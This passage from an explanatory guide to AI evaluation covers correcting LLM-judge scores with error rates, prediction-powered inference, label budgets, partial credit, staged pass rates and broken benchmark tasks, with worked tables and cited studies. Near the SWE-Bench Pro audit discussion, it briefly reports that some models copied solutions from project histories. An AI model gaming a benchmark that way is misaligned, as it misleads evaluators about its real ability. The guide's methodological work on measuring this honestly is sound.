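The formula assumes that the expert labels are right and that the judge's error rates on the labelled sample also hold for the outputs it is scoring. If s + t = 1, the judge accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. The closer s + t is to 1, the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs. A 2-point error in q shifts the corrected score by 2.4 points when s + t is 1.85, but by 20 points when it is 1.10.

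The correction can produce an impossible score. For example, if a judge accepts 5% of a model's outputs but its measured false acceptance rate is 10%, the corrected score is negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such error rates are incompatible with the observed share. The labelled sample may be too small, or it may come from a different kind of output.

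### Why each model needs its own error rates

In this hypothetical comparison, the same judge scores two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted (q) | 70% | 68% |
| Correct outputs accepted (s) | 95% | 86% |
| Wrong outputs rejected (t) | 90% | 99% |
| Corrected score | 0.60/0.85 ≈ 71% | 0.67/0.85 ≈ 79% |

Model A has the higher raw score, but Model B is right more often. Out of 1,000 outputs from each model, about 706 of A's are correct, and the judge accepts 671 of those plus 29 wrong ones, for a total of 700. About 788 of B's are correct, and the judge accepts 678 of those plus 2 wrong ones, for a total of 680. This could happen if B writes correct answers in forms the judge doesn't recognise, while A's wrong answers are more convincing.

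Measuring s and t on one model and using them for both saves expensive expert time, but it can't change which model ranks higher. As long as s + t is above 1, a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected one. With A's error rates, for example, B's corrected score would be 68%, still behind A. Using shared rates only widens the gap between the models, even if the wrong one is ahead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last method, PPI++, combines the judge's scores with expert labels differently.

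| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the formula with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval well away from zero. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's biology answers, where s + t was 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

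Fiedler recommends comparing s + t − 1 between models before sharing error rates. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing, but sharing can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still gave the wrong answer. In the hypothetical example, s + t − 1 is 0.85 for both models, so this check would miss the problem. Comparing s and t separately as well is safer.

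### How the labelled sample affects the interval

A corrected score is uncertain because the judge marked a limited number of outputs and because experts labelled a limited number to measure s and t. Lee and colleagues' interval includes both:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p)²t(1 − t)/m<sub>0</sub>] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge marked, and m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the labelled sample. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the corrected score. The paper also adjusts slightly for small samples.

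Suppose the judge marks 1,000 outputs from each of Models A and B, and experts label a separate random sample of 100 from each. B leads by 8 points, but the interval for that lead runs from −2 to 19, so B may not be better. With 300 labels per model, the interval runs from 1 to 15. Having the judge mark more outputs without adding labels would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating s and t.

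When few outputs are correct, the judge's false acceptance rate matters most. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from estimating the test's false positive rate, because the labelled sample included only 32 people without HIV. The same problem arises with a very hard benchmark, where most outputs are wrong.

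Lee and colleagues suggest labelling more of whichever kind of output contributes more uncertainty. For Model B, their rule means labelling about eight correct outputs for every wrong one. That ratio is hard to achieve, because nobody knows which outputs are correct until experts have labelled them, and choosing outputs by the judge's verdict would distort s and t. A random sample of B's outputs would already contain nearly four correct ones for each wrong one.

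### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without using s and t. It takes the judge's score on a large set of outputs and adds the experts' score minus the judge's, averaged over a small random sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 68% of 10,000 outputs. Experts label another 200 from the same model and find 156 correct (78%), while the judge accepts 134 of those 200 (67%). On the labelled outputs, the judge's score is 11 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the model is 68 + 11 = 79%. If the judge rejected 23 correct outputs and accepted 1 incorrect output, the 95% interval is ±4.6 points. The experts' labels alone would give 78%, ±5.7 points.

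PPI++ adjusts how much weight (λ) to give the judge:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the expert labels. The best value in this example is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 78.6% ± 4.0 points. Reaching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 420 labels instead of 200. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the expert labels, whereas the correction formula becomes unstable.

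In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' responses. They used 10% of the votes as labels, fewer than 50 for each pair of models. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. Those from the correction formula were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about the win rate. Fitting p, s and t together by maximum likelihood did about as well as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version of that approach that lets the error rates differ between kinds of output.

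Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the correction formula, because PPI can give a wrong estimate when the labelled sample has a different share of correct outputs from the test set. On a test set where half the outputs are correct, their judge with s = 0.9 and t = 0.7 accepts 60%, which is 10 points too many. On a labelled sample where only a quarter are correct, it accepts 45%, or 20 points too many. PPI would subtract those 20 points from the 60% and report 40% instead of 50%. The correction formula would still give 50%.

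That advantage depends on s and t staying the same, which they didn't in Fiedler's biology case. If experts can label a random sample of the outputs under test, PPI++ is the better choice. The correction formula is mainly useful when the labels have to come from elsewhere and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates are similar on the outputs under test.

Neither method works without expert labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's choices between pairs of outputs alone contain no information about how much of a preference for, say, longer answers reflects quality rather than bias.

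### How many labels a judge can save

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for planning. If the judge marks far more outputs than the experts do, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts':

R² = p(1 − p)(s + t − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

The next table applies this rule to a model that is right 70% of the time. It shows roughly how many randomly chosen outputs experts must label for a 95% interval of ±5 points. Halving the interval would take four times as many labels.

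| Judge's s and t | Expert labels alone | PPI++ | Correction formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 320 | 70 | 90 |
| 90% | 320 | 130 | 220 |
| 80% | 320 | 220 | 680 |
| 70% | 320 | 280 | 2,000 |

With a weak judge, the correction formula needs more labels than plain expert grading. Lee and colleagues' results imply that if s and t are equal, both must be at least 85% before the formula can do better than the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

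The judge also saves a smaller share of the labels as the model under test improves, because a larger share of the judge's rejections are mistaken. If s and t are both 90%, the judge saves about 60% of the labels when the model is right 70% of the time, but only 39% when the model is right 90% of the time.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model gives correct answers, no unbiased method can save more than half of the expert labels, however many outputs the judge marks. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible savings were often well below half. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings exceeded half only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

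The limit applies when labels are sampled at random and judging is about as hard as answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels. Judges with good references can therefore exceed the limit, but judges of new research proofs usually have none.

A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge agreeing with experts 95% of the time could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5. Researchers can therefore trust its ranking only when models score more than 10 points apart, unless they know more about its errors. Leading models are often much closer.

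Comparing two models can take fewer expert labels if experts grade both models' answers to the same questions. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that this paired design was generally more efficient on six sets of machine translations. With this design, the saving from using a judge depends on how well its predictions of the difference between the two answers' expert scores correlate with the actual difference. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number of labels needed by about 36%. A judge can score each model fairly accurately overall and still predict these differences poorly.

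### What to report

Readers need enough detail to redo the correction. A report on Model B might include the following.

| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Raw score | The judge accepted 680 of 1,000 outputs (68%) |
| Corrected score | 79%, from the correction formula, with error rates measured on Model B |
| Interval | 73% to 84% (95%), including uncertainty from both the test outputs and the labelled sample |
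| Judge version | Exact model and release date, settings, and number of runs per output |
| Prompt | Full text, including any examples and whether the judge saw a reference |
| Labelled sample | 300 other outputs from Model B, chosen at random and labelled by two experts. The judge accepted 203 of the 236 correct ones and rejected 63 of the 64 wrong ones |

Small changes to a judge's prompt can have large effects on the measured score. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the worked examples in the prompt. Skewing the examples towards "yes" raised measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points, although the answers being judged were the same. An equal skew towards "no" had no comparable effect.

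A report comparing models should give s and t for each model and an interval for the difference between the models' corrected scores. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when these figures look bad, rather than picking the method with the most favourable result.

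## Reading partial and intermediate results

Even an accurate score can mislead readers who misunderstand what it measures or assume it is final. An average may include credit for incomplete work. A pass rate may come from an early check such as compilation. A provisional score may change when more runs finish or someone audits the benchmark.

### Partial credit and solved problems

Suppose two models attempt the six problems of a mathematical olympiad, each worth 7 points.

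| | Grades | Total | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7, 7, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 25 of 42 (60%) | 2 of 6 |
| Model B | 7, 7, 7, 4, 0, 0 | 25 of 42 (60%) | 3 of 6 |

The total measures a model's progress across all the problems, and the number solved is how many complete proofs it produced. Someone who needs finished proofs would prefer Model B. Model A made progress on every problem, which may be more useful to a mathematician who can complete the proofs.

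The number of problems counted as solved depends on the pass mark. If 4 points were enough, one model would have solved three problems and the other four. In a 2026 test on research mathematics, graders accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to fix. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers were borderline under this standard, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

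The total depends on how many points the scale allows for incomplete work. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains that Olympiad markers give partial credit sparingly. The automatic grader from Luong and colleagues can give only 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. If all the incomplete proofs in the example lack a major part, it can give them at most 1 point each, so Model A's total falls to 18 or less and Model B's to 22 or less.

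*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, shows how much the choice of summary can matter. Seven models attempted each task five times. The engineer who wrote each task also wrote a weighted list of criteria for grading the attempts.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, with partial credit | 67.3% | 63.7% |
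| Runs that earned full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 9 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can make several attempts and recognise a good one. It is also slightly ahead in the second row, which gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, although Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest GPT-6 Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. GPT-6 Astra's consistency matters more to someone who will repeat a task it is known to handle. The models' average scores are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

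Partial credit is most useful for comparing models that rarely finish a task. Four of the other models earned full credit in only 1% to 4% of runs, which would make them hard to tell apart by that measure alone. Their average scores ranged from 32% to 40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

A patch that scores 67% may still be missing the hardest or most important part of the work, so the benchmark limits partial credit. If a patch fails an essential criterion, its score is capped, for example at 60%. On some tasks, a patch scores 0 if it violates a basic condition, such as not changing the project's own tests. Without these rules, Opus would have scored 3.7 points higher.

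Changing the judge can also affect partial credit more than the number of complete successes. On the multi-turn banking tasks in *Bank-World* (2026), Claude Opus had the highest rate of complete successes under both judges. It also had the highest average reward under one judge, but Gemini led by 0.005 under the other. All of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Pass rates at each stage

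In this hypothetical example, two versions of a model attempt the same 200 programming tasks. Each row counts only outputs that also passed every earlier stage.

| Stage | Requirement | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The extractor finds a usable program | 180 (90%) | 196 (98%) |
| Compilation | The program compiles | 120 (60%) | 170 (85%) |
| Tests | It passes every test | 80 (40%) | 88 (44%) |
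| Judge | A judge finds that it does what the task asked | 68 (34%) | 70 (35%) |
| Expert | An expert accepts it | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |

The new version compiles far more often, but experts accept no more of its programs. This can happen if the model has mainly learned to avoid compiler errors, because a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. If experts review only a sample, the last row should be an estimate with an interval.

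Every percentage in the table is a share of all 200 tasks. If the test row counted only programs that compiled, the pass rate would fall from 67% (80 of 120) to 52% (88 of 170), and the new version would look worse even though it passed the tests on more tasks.

In *PonyEval*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 291 tasks in the programming language Pony. They report results as a share of the patches each model produced, and warn readers not to treat these as success rates for the whole benchmark. The published percentages are consistent with only a few patch counts (77, 154 or 231 for Kimi-K3, for example), which is enough to work out the last column of this table.

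| Model | Patches that compiled | Patches that resolved the task | Share of all 291 tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 79.2% | 24.7% | 7%, 13% or 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 18.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 64.9% | 18.2% | 18% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38.4% | 12.0% | 5% or 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.5% | 10.2% | 8% |

Kimi-K3 has the best rate per patch, but it could rank anywhere from first to last over all the tasks. Some patches may be missing because a provider refused a request or an account ran out of quota, which isn't evidence of poor programming. The rate per patch is useful for judging the patches, but it compares models fairly only if they produced patches for equally difficult tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's patches compiled much more often than GLM-5.2's, yet about the same share of each model's patches resolved the task.

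In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write tests that could tell correct patches from wrong ones. They counted all 619 tasks in every rate, so excluding failed runs couldn't raise a score. GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch on 59.3% of tasks, rejected every wrong patch on 47.7%, and accepted every correct patch on 28.6%. They met all three conditions on only 9.2%. The three separate rates are consistent with any combined rate from 0 to 28.6%, so the combined rate has to be measured directly.

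Claude Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6-sol with the reference patch (68.2%) but met all three conditions on only 7.1% of tasks. The difference between the two models' combined rates could be due to chance. Meeting all three conditions is also very hard, because a task has 133 other patches on average and a single wrong verdict fails the task.

Experts can also accept changes that don't do what they were meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers merged. Nine either didn't significantly speed up the main workload or slowed it down.

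Benchmarks also leave out tasks that don't run reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* gives a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, based on 477 of the 500 tasks. The score on all 500 would have been 71.5% if GPT-5 had failed every missing task, or 76.1% if it had passed them all. According to Epoch AI, other evaluations around that time used 484 or 489 tasks.

Leaving out individual runs can have a similar effect. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded runs that reached a limit on steps or output and ran them again, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 runs had counted as zeros alongside the 500 scored ones, Opus's average would have been about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra. Scoring them as zeros may be too harsh, because an unfinished patch can earn partial credit, but a user with the same limits would face those failures.

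### Provisional scores and broken tasks

If a model has finished 100 of 200 tasks and passed 60, its final score could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The current 60% is a good estimate only if the finished tasks are typical of all 200. It could easily be too high if easy tasks finish sooner.

Early scores can also change with the settings. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* reported 23.3% for GPT-5. A later leaderboard, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, reported 36.3% with no spending cap and a limit of 250 turns. It described the results as "initial runs and subject to change". The different settings probably explain much of the increase. The later score's 95% interval of about ±3.5 points covers uncertainty from the limited number of tasks but not the effect of changing the settings.

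The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time OpenAI published its audit, in which two reviews judged 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks broken. Some of the passes must therefore have been on broken tasks.

| | Review by agents and a researcher | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks the top model passed | 587 | 587 |
| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
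| Possible pass rate on the other tasks | 73% to 100% | 70% to 100% |

At least 56 of the top model's passes must have come from broken tasks, since there were only 531 others. Those passes account for at least 8 percentage points of its score, or at least 14 by the engineers' count. The real numbers could be much higher.

Subtracting the broken tasks from the score doesn't give the true result. A weak test can accept a wrong patch, but an overly strict test may still accept a correct patch that happens to use the expected name. The tests on broken tasks may also have rejected some correct patches.

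A model can score higher than the share of sound tasks. The top model had already scored 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. The same caution applies to a reader's comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which classes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. If 24% were literally unsolvable, no model could score above 76%.

That post describes an audit of 100 random tasks, which found some tests that could pass incorrect programs and others that would fail correct ones. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another task, the tests expected an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of".

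With results for each task, evaluators could calculate the pass rate on the tasks that the audit didn't find broken. Some of those passes might still not be genuine. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A better estimate requires rerunning the models on repaired tasks, without access to the solutions.

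### When gradual progress looks sudden

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities, such as arithmetic, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that scoring methods caused most of these jumps. If each part of an answer is right with probability p, and the parts are independent, the chance that all L parts are right is p<sup>L</sup>. For a 10-digit answer, this gives:

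| Chance that each digit is right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but the share of complete answers it gets right stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this pattern, because a model that gets 0.6% of answers right is more likely than not to score zero on 100 questions.

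Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic by GPT-3 models. The jumps disappeared when they counted the changes needed to correct each answer instead of requiring an exact match. When they kept exact matching but added more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

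Some jumps in performance remain when the measure changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found jumps on three tasks even with measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Performance on MMLU began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability that models gave to the correct option.

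The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. Under that criterion, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not count as a jump.

A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed suddenly, though some changes may be sudden. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) points out that combining several requirements can produce the same effect, as when an answer counts only if every field is right. These jumps can still matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Tracking partial results as well can help developers see progress before the first complete successes.

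### Noise between checkpoints

Developers often test a model during training, using saved copies called checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. A 1-point gain from one checkpoint to the next could therefore easily be noise, and reporting only the best of the 30 would tend to overstate the model's ability.

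The researchers compare this noise with the differences between models:

signal-to-noise ratio = (largest difference between models / their average score) / (standard deviation across final checkpoints / average score across those checkpoints)

A benchmark with a high ratio is better for choosing between training methods. Heineman and colleagues tested this with small and large models that an earlier study had trained on 25 different collections of text. They compared the collections in pairs and checked how often the one that was better for the small models was also better for the large models. The results matched more often on benchmarks with higher ratios (a correlation of 0.79).

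On a set of mathematics problems, predictions based on exact answers were right only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Predictions based on the probability that the models gave to the reference answer's text were right 90% of the time. This probability is a useful guide during training, but it doesn't show that a model can produce a correct answer. On SQuAD, a reading test, however, using it made forecasts of a larger model's performance less accurate.

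Averaging several checkpoints slightly raised the share of correct predictions across all 30 benchmarks combined, from 68.9% to 71.3%. But averaging can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, repeating the same tasks gave 95% intervals of ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, while allowing for a different sample of tasks gave intervals of ±3.3 to ±5.5 points.

### Questions to ask

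These questions apply to any early or mid-range score.

1. How many outputs met the full acceptance standard, and how many came close to the pass mark?
2. Did each model get one attempt per task or several, and does the score use the average or the best?
3. Which tasks or runs are missing, and what would the score be if they all counted as failures?
4. Which checks have the outputs not yet been through?
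5. Did the models have the same tools, time and spending limits?
6. Has anyone audited the tasks, and are results available for each one?
7. Is the difference larger than the usual variation between checkpoints, repeated runs and samples of tasks?
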